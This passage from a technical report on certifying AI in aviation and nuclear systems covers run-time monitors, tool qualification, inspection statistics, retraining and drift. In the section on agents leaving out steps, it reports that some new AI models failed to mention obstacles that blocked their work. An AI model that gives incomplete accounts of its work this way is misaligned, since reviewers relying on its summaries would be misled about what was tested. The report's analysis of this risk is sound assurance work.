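SCOD, a method on Cofer's list of tools, considers changes to the network's weights that would hardly affect its answers on the training data. If such a change would alter the answer to a new image, the training data did not determine that answer, and the monitor treats the image as unfamiliar. But a network can still be right about an unfamiliar image or wrong about a familiar one. In the taxiing demonstration, the monitor that compared images with the training data only helped the system resume after it had slowed or stopped.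 *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2023) combines monitoring in operation with statistical analysis of the network during design.

False alarms can easily outnumber real ones. If a monitor makes ten checks a second and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, it will raise one about every 28 hours. If the model makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 hours, that is about 360 false alarms for each real one. A needless stop on a taxiway is a nuisance, but a needless change of controller just before touchdown could be dangerous. Moving the threshold closer to the limit reduces false alarms but leaves the backup less time to act. ASTM expects the designer to specify an acceptable rate of false alarms.

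### Functions with no simple backup

A taxiing aircraft can stop, a reactor can trip and a gas station can close its inlet valve. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that an aeroplane in flight can instead circle in a safe place, but this works only while it has fuel and does not help an aircraft a few feet above the runway. Grid operators have a similar problem because switching off the grid would cause the blackout they are trying to prevent.

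Perception is even harder to monitor, because a monitor must detect an obstacle some other way to notice that the network has missed it. If a simple program could do that reliably, the designers would hardly need the network. Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network they protect. The questions that AVSI (2020) set for the AFE 87 study also included under what conditions a simplex architecture cannot work.

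Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the requirement that the backup controller be verified, so it can even be another neural network. The system checks each backup plan before it is needed and keeps the last one that passed. If the complex controller's next command would leave no safe plan, the system carries out the saved one. In a case study with groups of F-16s, this provably prevented collisions even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. The proof depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move. The checks also require the other aircraft's positions, so the method helps more with control than with perception.

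### People as the backup

ASTM allows a human to serve as the recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an example from an FAA software specialist in which a monitor is the first backup for a machine-learning autopilot and the second is the pilot, who can disconnect the autopilot or take the controls. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of unmanned aircraft in which the safety system was independent of the autopilot, and either the system or a pilot could start a contingency manoeuvre.

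Boeing (2025) likewise says pilots would constantly monitor its automatic taxiing system, as they do an autopilot. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports that Boeing has demonstrated machine-learning-based taxiing in a project with EASA to establish what regulators should require.

Constant monitoring is demanding when failures are rare. A pilot who used the model from the earlier calculation for 800 hours a year would see a dangerous mistake about once every 12 years. A pilot may also have too little time to respond. The Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in the simulator, and in ten seconds the taxiing aircraft in the earlier example would drift nearly 9 metres sideways. Reactor operators can be a more credible backup when an accident develops slowly enough for them to diagnose it.

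### Should a monitor lower the model's assurance level?

Industry supporters of run-time assurance say a complex function can lack the usual evidence if the rest of the system is assured rigorously. ASTM presents the approach as an alternative to assurance during design for functions that are hard to certify by traditional methods. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the function needs level A, the monitor, the switch and the backup need it too. The applicant may still claim partial credit for any assurance the complex function does have.

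EASA is stricter, since it gives no such credit for items inside a machine-learning constituent. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that run-time monitors are being explored as one means of compliance. A monitor might therefore help an applicant meet EASA's objectives without reducing them.

The FAA's position is less settled. One of its specialists helped write F3269, but that does not make it FAA policy. The Collins cruise-level case reveals little about how the FAA views monitors, because that function was already at level D. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the FAA research report from June 2026, assessed run-time assurance and recommended further research on real-time monitoring.

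How much credit a monitor should get depends on how well engineers can establish its reliability. Suppose the monitor and backup together fail to stop one in 1,000 of the model's dangerous mistakes. To meet a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the model could then make at most one such mistake in a million hours, even if all the failures are independent. Showing that by testing would take about 3 million failure-free hours, so the model would still need substantial assurance of its own.

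If engineers can instead prove that the monitor and backup handle every dangerous command, the model's mistakes affect only how often the backup interrupts it. Such a proof is most realistic where the monitor can measure the danger directly with sensors the model does not use, as with an altitude limit or a taxiway edge. EASA's refusal to give credit looks too strict for those functions, but it is reasonable for obstacle detection. Even ASTM, which supports the approach, tells designers not to use a monitor to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

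Process plants already divide the work in a similar way. At the gas station, a trained model sets the operating pressure and a conventional shutdown function protects the pipes. This arrangement works as long as the model does not trigger the shutdown function too often.

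## AI tools in inspection, verification and licensing work

Companies and regulators also use AI tools that are not installed in the aircraft or plant. Such a tool might look for cracks, write a test or draft a licence application. Its mistakes reach the product only if its users fail to catch them, so the evidence it needs depends mainly on how well they check its output.

### When a tool needs qualification

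In September 2026, EASA briefed aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific on the rule for qualifying AI tools. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Skimming a 400-page AI draft would not meet this condition. An organisation that relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that suits the risk.

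Aviation has long applied the same rule to conventional tools. DO-330, a 2011 companion to DO-178C, sets out how to qualify them, and the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as a method. The tool qualification level (TQL) runs from 1, the strictest, to 5. It depends on the level of the airborne software and on what the tool does, as LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* sets out:

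| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It automates a check, and the applicant uses the result to reduce other work too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It automates a check, and the applicant claims credit only for that check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The middle row is stricter at Levels A and B because DO-178C relies on several checks in succession. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that using one tool's result to drop a different check leaves an applicant with fewer chances to catch an error. To qualify a tool, the user writes down what it has to do, installs it and tests it where it will run. The developer supplies evidence about the tool itself, which from TQL-4 upwards includes a description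 of everything it can do.

Suppose a language model writes code for the elevator controller. If nobody checked the code, the model would need qualification at TQL-1, which requires evidence about the tool much like that for Level A software. Nobody can supply that evidence for a model with billions of parameters, so the practical course is to review and test the code as if a person had written it. A model that only checks code against a coding standard would need TQL-5. Its user could test it on programs with known violations, but would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

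Other industries are writing similar rules. The draft of ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to a June 2026 workshop presentation by ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

### Probability of detection

It makes little sense to verify an inspection tool's output fully, because that would mean inspecting the part again. Engineers instead measure how often the tool finds flaws that they already know about. Their main measure is the probability of detection, which rises with the size of the flaw. Suppose that trials on cracks a millimetres deep fit this curve:

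probability of detection = a⁴ / (1 + a⁴)

The inspection would find 6% of cracks 0.5 mm deep, half of those 1 mm deep and 94% of those 2 mm deep. Its detection rate would reach 90% at about 1.7 mm. Trials include a limited number of cracks, so engineers add a margin for statistical uncertainty. According to *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019), the usual result is the smallest crack that the inspection finds with 90% probability, at 95% confidence. Aviation researchers also use this measure. *A Statistical Framework for Improved Automatic Flaw Detection in Nondestructive Evaluation Images* (2017) used images from an FAA-funded study of how reliably ultrasonic inspection finds flaws in forgings, which manufacturers machine into parts such as engine disks.

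For cracks of one size, the quickest demonstration is to inspect 29 of them and find them all. If the true probability of detection were only 90%, the chance of a perfect score would be:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

That is just under 5%. With 28 cracks the chance would be 5.2%, which is slightly too high. An inspection that misses one crack has to find 45 out of 46.

The 29 cracks must all be different. A frozen model gives the same answer every time it reads the same scan, so 29 readings of one crack count as one. Making metal specimens with real cracks is expensive, so developers often copy the recorded echo of a crack into scans of flaw-free metal. These "virtual flaws" are useful for training but provide less independent evidence in a test. A perfect score also doesn't measure false calls, since a tool that flagged every part of every scan would find all 29 cracks.

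### Trials on welds

In ultrasonic testing, a probe sends high-frequency sound into the metal and records the echoes. Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, tested a commercial AI system for the NRC on mock-ups of welds between different metals, a common joint in reactor piping. The system found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies that it found 37 of 40. The 95% bounds on its probability of detection ran from about 81% to 99%, so the test did not demonstrate a detection probability of at least 90%.

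The report gives a false-call probability of 44%, but precision, the share of the system's calls that were real flaws, is easier to interpret. It was also 0.44, which implies about 47 false calls alongside the 37 correct ones. A newer version of the model found every flaw but made more false calls. Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, a September 2025 summary of the tests, still lists a high false-call rate as a limitation.

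The researchers also trained their own networks. On one pipe section, a network missed 8 of 270 images that contained flaws and raised no false alarms. Another missed 1 of 269 but raised false alarms on 183 of 327 clean images. Which network is better depends on whether someone has time to check the false alarms.

In one test, a network trained on saw cuts in a flat steel plate missed the flaws in all 128 flawed images from a pipe section with fatigue cracks. It still classified about 73% of all the images correctly, because the other 352 showed no flaw. An applicant who reported only that accuracy would have hidden the tool's failure to detect any of the cracks.

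### From a US field trial to Ringhals

AI has gone furthest in inspecting reactor vessel heads. The head is the thick steel lid of a pressurised water reactor, and 60 to 80 tubes pass through it. Analysts search about four miles of ultrasonic data for signs of cracking that may occupy a quarter of an inch.

In an October 2022 technical brief, EPRI described a trial at a US plant in which an AI tool ran alongside the normal inspection. The tool flagged 2% of the data from 78 tubes, which cut the amount to review from 4.4 miles to 463 feet. EPRI's analysts reached the same results as the plant's inspection company. They could not identify a cause in the tube for about 13% of the flags, and most of the rest came from harmless features that a person still had to look at.

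Even when the tool agrees with the human inspectors, both may have missed a flaw. An earlier EPRI test provides better evidence on this point, because it used data from a plant where inspectors had overlooked or misjudged flaws in several successive inspections. The tool flagged every flawed region, but it marked 13% of the data to do so.

The first use that needed a regulator's approval came in 2025 at two reactors of the Ringhals plant in Sweden, according to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025). After the model passed qualification, the developers froze it so that the plant would keep using the approved version. This ruled out retraining the model on site, as EPRI's team had done in the US trial to stop it from flagging a harmless condition.

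The Swedish qualification body approved mock-ups with known flaws, which EPRI shipped from the United States. In the blind part of the test, the model had to flag every flaw before any analyst could see the data, and it did. The analysts then made their own calls using the flagged areas and the full data set, and all of them passed. Analysts have to be tested with the model because they can still dismiss a flaw that it has flagged correctly.

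### How inspectors use the flags

Human inspection is also an imperfect standard. In 1989, a fan disk broke apart in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10, which crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing more than 100 people. The NTSB found that inspectors at the airline's engine shop had missed a fatigue crack in the disk. EPRI (2025) lists inspector fatigue, distraction and the lack of an independent review among the causes of missed flaws in nuclear inspections.

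What a tool does for this problem depends on how people work with it. Suppose it misses 5% of flaws, an inspector who reads all the data misses 10%, and the two miss flaws independently:

| Arrangement | Flaws missed |
|---|---|
| The inspector works alone | 10% |
| The inspector reads everything, and someone also follows up the tool's flags | 0.5% |
| The inspector reads only the flagged regions, with the usual attention | 14.5% |
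| The inspector reads only the flagged regions and misses just 1% of the flaws there | 6% |

The same tool can cut the number of missed flaws by a factor of 20 or raise it by nearly half. Supporters of AI-assisted inspection hope for the result in the last row, since an analyst who has to review only 2% of the data should be more alert. EPRI's figures make that plausible, because an analyst needs about 2 minutes per tube with the tool, compared with 90 minutes of concentrated work without it. The 0.5% figure is probably too optimistic, because a faint echo is hard for both the tool and the inspector to detect.

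At Ringhals, the analysts began by reviewing all the data themselves because they did not trust the model. Within several days they were confident that it was missing nothing, and in the second outage the plant used it fully from the start. The blind qualification test is better evidence for that confidence than those few days, because flaws in reactor heads are rare. If the scans contained none, a model that flagged nothing would have looked just as reliable.

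A plant can also use such a tool without relying on it. EPRI suggests that the operator run it on results that an outside inspection company has already delivered. This use needs no qualification and adds the independent review that is often missing, though it saves no work in the original inspection.

### When one model writes the code and the tests

People can check AI-written code the same way they check a programmer's, partly with automated tools. For example, *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) checked code from products such as ChatGPT and Gemini against MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical software. The models it examined are now out of date, and code that follows all the rules can still do the wrong thing.

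Tests should catch that, unless the same model writes them. If a model misreads the "and" in the earlier stall-warning rule as "or", it may write faulty code and then tests that count the faulty behaviour as correct. Every test would pass with full structural coverage. DO-178C requires independence for many checks at the higher levels because authors tend to overlook their own mistakes. Applicants should apply the same principle to models and have a person work out the expected results from the requirement. A second model is a weaker safeguard, since it may have been trained on much the same text.

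Conventional code generators make mistakes as well. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) deals with Copilot, a language for writing run-time monitors that is unrelated to Microsoft's assistant of the same name. Copilot's generator turns a specification into C code, and users have reported generated code that read outside its allotted memory or handled lists of values incorrectly. To catch such errors, a separate program checks whether each piece of generated code behaves as its specification requires. If that check is sound, nobody has to trust the generator, and it would not matter if an AI system had written the code.

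### Proofs and hazard analyses

A machine-checked proof can take a long time to write but is quick to check. The author, who can be a person or an AI system, writes every step in a formal language, and a small program called a kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before. An applicant could therefore use AI to prove properties of conventional code that nobody had time to prove by hand.

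The applicant still has to make sure that the right theorem is being proved. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (2026) is about automatically translating written requirements into linear temporal logic, a notation for how a system behaves over time. At the gas station, the inlet valve must close within three seconds of the pressure passing 18 bar. If an AI system translated this as "the valve eventually closes", it could then correctly prove the property for a valve that takes an hour to close. An engineer must therefore read the translated requirement and any assumptions the proof depends on, which may come to a page, compared with thousands of pages for the proof.

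A hazard analysis has no equivalent of a proof assistant's kernel to check it. Suppose an AI system correctly describes 20 ways in which the altitude adviser could cause harm. A reviewer can confirm all 20 and still miss a twenty-first, such as a busy crew accepting a plausible but wrong altitude. To find it, the reviewer has to repeat the search, and may be less inclined to do so if a well-written list looks complete. It is safer for the safety team to draw up its own list first and then check the AI's list for anything it missed. This arrangement also gave the lowest figure in the inspection example.

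### Steps that an agent leaves out

Anyone who signs for test evidence needs to know which tests were not run. If an AI agent is assigned 500 tests and cannot find the data for ten of them, it must report those ten. Current agents do not always do so. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that in two alignment tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

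An applicant should therefore not use an agent's own summary as a certification record. If the summary leaves out a skipped test, it could mislead a reviewer, just as the missing removal record misled Boeing's inspector at Renton. The software that runs the tests can record how many the plan called for, how many ran and how many failed, and the agent should not be able to edit that record. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a study of independent assurance for software that AI agents write, was released with the prompts, the generated evidence and a log of every deviation from the registered plan. Applicants could also keep this kind of material.

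### Licensing documents and the regulator's own AI

Nuclear companies mostly use language models to handle documents. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the AI company Atomic Canyon and several industry groups released their Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) to the groups' member plants. It helps staff find information in very large collections of records. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that the release followed a six-month pilot, with Constellation Energy among the early users.

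Staff can open and check a record that the assistant cites, but they cannot see a relevant record that it failed to find. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) labels all the screenshots from EPRI's pilot "unverified output".

Applicants are also trying AI for licensing work. The agendas of the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* for 2025 and 2026 include talks by Duke Energy on licence renewal, by Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory on faster licensing, and by an industry group on a pilot called RegCheckr.

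Error rates for AI tools in this work are much harder to find than accounts of their use. Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework for Certification*, note that there are no open measures designed for aviation language models, so developers use general knowledge tests. They think the industry is unlikely to adopt such models seriously until such measures exist. ANS's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* reports a project to develop suitable tests for the nuclear industry.

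Stoppa and colleagues are building a database of aviation rules for AI tools to use, and are trying out human checks of randomly chosen entries. The arithmetic is the same as for failure-free testing. If reviewers checked 300 of 100,000 entries and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were wrong. Almost 1,000 entries could still be wrong, possibly including a rule that an applicant needs.

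The NRC also uses AI in its work as the regulator. It introduced its first internal tool, SimplifAI, in 2025. *NRC's AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025) describes plans for 2026 to try out AI agents and to use AI in acceptance reviews, which decide whether an application is complete enough to examine. The agency's strategic plan, by Flanders, also lists licence renewals, environmental reviews and requests to run reactors at higher power. In June 2026, the NRC's chief data officer, Basia Sall, said that AI was shortening review times. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) puts the saving at months.

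A faster review is an improvement only if the staff still catch as many problems. The plan groups its measures of success under headings such as productivity, adoption and public confidence, but has none for errors that reviewers miss. Common-cause failure is also a risk. If an applicant's model leaves out an accident scenario and the regulator checks the application with a similar model, the check may miss the omission.

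The NRC could measure this in much the same way that the Swedish body tested the inspection model. Its staff could take old applications, remove or alter important items, and give them to reviewers who use the AI tool and do not know what has changed. If the staff planted 29 such defects and the reviewers found them all, the agency would have the same evidence of 90% detection that it expects of an inspection method, at least for those kinds of defects.

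## Retraining, updates and monitoring after approval

An authority approves one version of a product, but aircraft and power plants outlast many versions of their software. The software changes as developers fix faults, chip makers stop producing processors, and customers ask for new functions. With conventional software, engineers can usually work out which parts of the approved evidence a change affects. This is much harder with a retrained model, because retraining can alter every parameter.

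### Major and minor changes

Aviation rules in the US and Europe classify changes to a type design as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. A manufacturer can usually approve minor changes itself, under procedures the authority has accepted, but major changes need the authority's approval. For equipment authorised under a technical standard order, the US rule counts a change as major if it requires a substantially complete new investigation of compliance. Retraining a network could require such an investigation even if the weights file stays the same size.

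Engineers classify a software change with a change impact analysis. They trace the change through the requirements and code, check which other functions share its data, memory or processor time, and decide which reviews and tests to repeat. If programmers correct one condition in the stall-warning rule, they rerun only the tests for that rule and the functions connected to it, because the program's structure limits which other code the correction can affect. A neural network has no such internal boundaries, so engineers can contain the effects of retraining only at its inputs and outputs, for example with conventional code that limits its output.

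The FAA expects every new version of a frozen model to go through safety assurance, which limits how often a developer can release one. It also wants assurance methods to include "sufficient and proportional strategies" for revisions, but does not say what these are. AVSI's 2020 study listed whether a model needs retraining, and how much, among the basic certification questions, and there is still no settled answer. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a South African study that draws on standards and expert interviews, finds that practical guidance for the operational phase remains vague or depends on processes led by developers and operators.

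### A runway model retrained for snow

Suppose a light aircraft uses a frozen neural network, much like Daedalean's, to find the runway in camera images. The developers trained it on 200,000 images, and the authority approved it at level C to advise the pilot. Pilots then report poor guidance in snow, so the developers add 10,000 snow images and retrain the network.

The developers first need to check whether the operational design domain (ODD) included snow. If it did not, they are asking the authority to approve a wider use. If it did, the original data were incomplete, and the developers should look for other conditions missing from the data. The change is probably major in both cases, because it is meant to alter how the system performs on an approach.

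The 10,000 new images also cover only about 19 approaches, at the rate Daedalean's camera records them. If the developers hold back five of those approaches for testing and the model handles all five, they can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than 45% of snowy approaches.

Retraining for snow can change the model's answers in clear weather too. A model with only two parameters shows why. Suppose it estimates a correction y from an image's brightness x:

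y = wx + b

Here x is −1 for a dark image, 1 for a bright one and 3 for snow. The original training set has ten dark and ten bright images, none of which needs a correction, so training sets w and b to zero. The developers then add one snow image that needs a correction of 4. Minimizing the total squared error now gives w = 0.4 and b = 0.13, so the correction is 1.33 for snow, 0.53 for bright images and −0.27 for dark ones. The model is now better on snow but worse on dark images, although the dark images in the training set did not change.

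A neural network's answers to different images depend on many of the same weights, so training it on snow can also change its answers to other images. These changes may be smaller than they would be for a straight line, because a network is more flexible, but the developers cannot assume so. Starting from the approved weights rather than random ones usually keeps the new model closer to the old one, but it does not guarantee that any particular answer stays the same.

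A retrained model's better overall score can hide new mistakes. Suppose the old model is wrong on 200 of 10,000 test images and the new one on 180. The new model may have corrected 120 of the old mistakes and made 100 new ones. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and the new mistakes might all involve one kind of runway. The developers should examine each new mistake before they claim an improvement.

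This table compares the retrained model with one whose weights stay the same while the compiler or processor changes:

| Evidence | Retrained with snow images | Same weights, new compiler or processor |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard assessment | Reuse if pilots use the guidance in the same way | Reuse |
| Requirements and ODD | Review, and amend if snow is new | Reuse |
| Checks of the original images and labels | Reuse | Reuse |
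| Checks of the new images and labels | Carry out in full | Not needed |
| Training record | Replace | Reuse |
| Accuracy across the ODD | Repeat every test and add new snow approaches | Reuse if the outputs match closely enough |
| Robustness tests and proofs | Repeat | Reuse if the margins cover the new rounding |
| Review of the source code that runs the network | Reuse | Reuse if the source code is the same |
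| Tests of the executable code, timing and memory | Confirm | Repeat |
| Threshold for rejecting unfamiliar images | Set and test again | Confirm |

### A new compiler or processor

Under DO-178C, a new compiler, or even new compiler settings, can invalidate earlier tests of the executable code. If the processor changes, developers must also repeat the tests that show the software and hardware work together. For a trained model, these changes are still much easier to assess than retraining, because the old version's outputs are the expected answers. Engineers can run both versions on millions of unlabelled images and measure the largest difference between their outputs.

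Engineers then have to decide how large a difference matters. In an NRC record of comments on early guidance for nuclear plants, one commenter suggested the example of a safety calculation that gives results within 1% of each other on two kinds of computer. The commenter considered the results essentially the same because the difference was smaller than the calculation's margin of error. That reasoning suits a network that estimates a distance, but for one that chooses between pieces of advice, engineers also need the margin between scores described earlier.

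### The questions in 10 CFR 50.59

An American reactor operator can make many changes without asking the NRC first. The rule that sets the limits, which eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* reproduces, covers changes to the plant or its procedures as the safety analysis report describes them. The operator needs a licence amendment if the change would alter the technical specifications in the licence, or if it would do any of the following:

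- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed, or in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, or depart from the method of analysis described in the report

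In NRC guidance for inspectors, plant engineers first determine whether the rule applies, then screen out changes that do not affect a design function, and then evaluate the rest against the eight criteria.

If the supplier of the pressure transmitter described in the nuclear section retrains the small network that corrects for temperature, the operator may want to install the new version in all four channels of the protection system. Measuring pressure is a design function, so the change needs a full evaluation. Industry guidance treats more than a doubling of a component's calculated likelihood of malfunction as more than a minimal increase, but there is no accepted way to calculate that likelihood for a trained model. The shared network could also cause a common-cause failure in which all four transmitters read low together. If the safety analysis assumes that only one transmitter fails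 at a time, this would be a malfunction with a different result from the one analyzed.

Since 2018, the NRC has let operators use the design, the development process and operating experience to argue that such a shared software failure is sufficiently unlikely. The development process and operating experience are weak evidence for new weights. For this transmitter, the design can still support the argument, because engineers can repeat the dense test of pressure and temperature for every new version. An operator could not do that for a camera system and would probably need a license amendment.

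The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would change 50.59 so that operators could use a probabilistic risk assessment to show that an increase in accident frequency or equipment malfunction is minimal. Operators with an approved programme for verifying their models and quantifying the uncertainty could also change some methods of safety analysis without asking the NRC first. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the current rule can force an operator to seek an amendment only because a better analysis tool differs from the one in its safety report.

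The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards describes proposed limits under which a change would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year to the frequency of core damage, and the plant's total frequency would have to stay below 10⁻⁴ per year. A plant that starts at 2 × 10⁻⁵ could in principle make 200 changes of 4 × 10⁻⁷ each before reaching that ceiling, which is five times its starting frequency. Operators would also have to preserve safety margins and defence in depth, but the committee found little guidance on how to judge either. It recommended that the NRC audit the first changes operators approve for themselves.

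As under Part 53, these limits would help an operator that uses AI only if the plant would be safe enough even if the model always failed. The proposal was still pending in late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change that the NRC had completed under the same executive order.

### Detecting drift

A frozen model can still become less accurate. Its inputs may shift, which engineers call data drift, for instance when a lens gets scratched or an airline starts flying to a snowier region. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes, as when an airport moves the start of its usable runway and leaves the old markings visible. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* proposes monitoring both inputs and outputs for departures from the pattern seen in training.

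For the runway model, a useful record would include the weights version, image brightness, the model's output and uncertainty estimate, and any occasion when the model rejected an image or the pilot ignored the guidance. Suppose the model normally rejects an image on 0.5% of approaches. In 10,000 approaches, the developers would expect about 50 with a rejection, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 80 is unlikely to be due to chance. Here too, the developers should count approaches rather than images.

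A rise in rejections shows that something has changed, but not that the guidance is wrong. To measure errors, engineers need a second source for the right answer. They can compare runway guidance with the recorded GPS track after landing, or check the altitude adviser's recommendations against the conventional calculation. An obstacle detector is harder to monitor because the obstacles it misses don't appear in its output log.

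Monitoring also works poorly for rare failures. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 3 million flight hours annually. If the rate of a dangerous failure doubles from 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the expected number of failures rises from 0.3 to 0.6 a year, which nobody could detect from a few years of records.

### From a report to a fleet-wide correction

The FAA treats monitoring a frozen model as part of the ordinary programme for keeping an aircraft type safe in service. US design approval holders must report certain failures, malfunctions and defects within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred. European holders have 72 hours to report a possible unsafe condition. Airlines also have reporting duties. The US list of events that manufacturers must report covers events such as fires, engine failures and flight control malfunctions, so a gradual loss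 of accuracy in snow might not be on it. The applicant and the authority should therefore agree at approval how much drift the company must report.

If the authority finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same type, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which operators must obey. For the runway model, a directive issued within days could ban its use in snow, and a second could require the retrained version months later. The early ban is essential because every aircraft using the model has the same fault.

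An interim directive may not be enough if it depends on the crew's response. In November 2018, after the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered that instructions for responding to unwanted tail movement be added to the 737 MAX flight manual. The Ethiopian Airlines accident followed four months later. The FAA issued the directive requiring corrected software in November 2020.

In the nuclear industry, operators and their suppliers must report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC proposed in September 2026 to clarify these duties, update the reporting of non-emergency events and cut routine reporting. Operators may already wait up to 24 months to send the NRC a summary of changes made under 50.59, so a model updated monthly could go through two dozen versions before the agency read about the first.

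### Approving the plan instead of each version

Regulators have started with frozen models because engineers can test, inspect and reproduce a fixed version. The drawback is that approving each new version delays improvements. If the retrained runway model is better in snow, pilots have to keep using the older one until the new one is approved.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices agree on a change plan in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests for each one and the results the maker will accept. The maker can then release updates that fit the plan without a new application. Under the NRC's similar proposal for analysis methods, the agency would approve an operator's process for checking models rather than each model. The proposal covers calculations, not equipment in the plant. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards expects it to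 suit suppliers with long experience and plenty of test data, and to be harder for developers of advanced reactors to use.

A plan for the runway model might allow new images from within the existing ODD, keep the network's structure fixed, and require fresh test approaches for each release. Its weakness is that the tests cover only problems its authors foresaw. Even if only one update in ten is unsafe and the tests catch 95% of those, monthly updates over 20 years would put about one unsafe version into service. Such plans are easiest to justify for components like the transmitter, where engineers can test nearly the whole input range for every update.

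Systems that learn in operation could adapt to an ageing sensor or a damaged control surface when there is no time to retrain on the ground. In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that adjusted the controls in flight to compensate for simulated failures.

If aircraft kept learning in service, a fleet of 1,000 could soon contain 1,000 different models, and experience with one aircraft would be weak evidence about the next. The FAA notes that nobody could qualify each version, so the applicant would have to assure the learning process itself. It suggests that new rules might require active performance monitoring or recurrent certification. Letting a system adjust a few parameters within limits that engineers have proved safe is a plausible first step, but unrestricted learning in a safety-critical function is not, because engineers can prove so little even about frozen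 networks.

### Products that outlast their models

Airliners often fly for 25 years or more, and Nuclear News reports that the NRC's proposal would let renewed reactor licences run for 40 years instead of 20. AI companies release new models every few months and may withdraw old ones within a year or two.

A manufacturer that owns a small frozen network can largely ignore this pace, since weights do not wear out. It will eventually have to move the network to a new processor, which is manageable. Retraining after 15 years is possible only if the company still has the images, labelling instructions, training program and software libraries it used, and a computer that can run the software.

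Models from outside suppliers are harder to maintain. A model that runs on the supplier's computers should not perform a safety function, because the buyer cannot freeze it. If the supplier delivers the weights, the buyer can store them and check them by checksum. But the buyer cannot by itself correct a fault that appears in snow without the training data. Many companies adapt a supplier's general model to their own task, and they have to repeat the adaptation and most of the testing when the supplier replaces that model.

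A buyer can keep the approved version and install a new release only if it corrects a safety or security fault, or brings a benefit that justifies producing the new evidence it requires. To do that for decades, the buyer needs a contract that guarantees an unchanged version, notice of known faults, and access to the training records if the supplier closes or drops the product.
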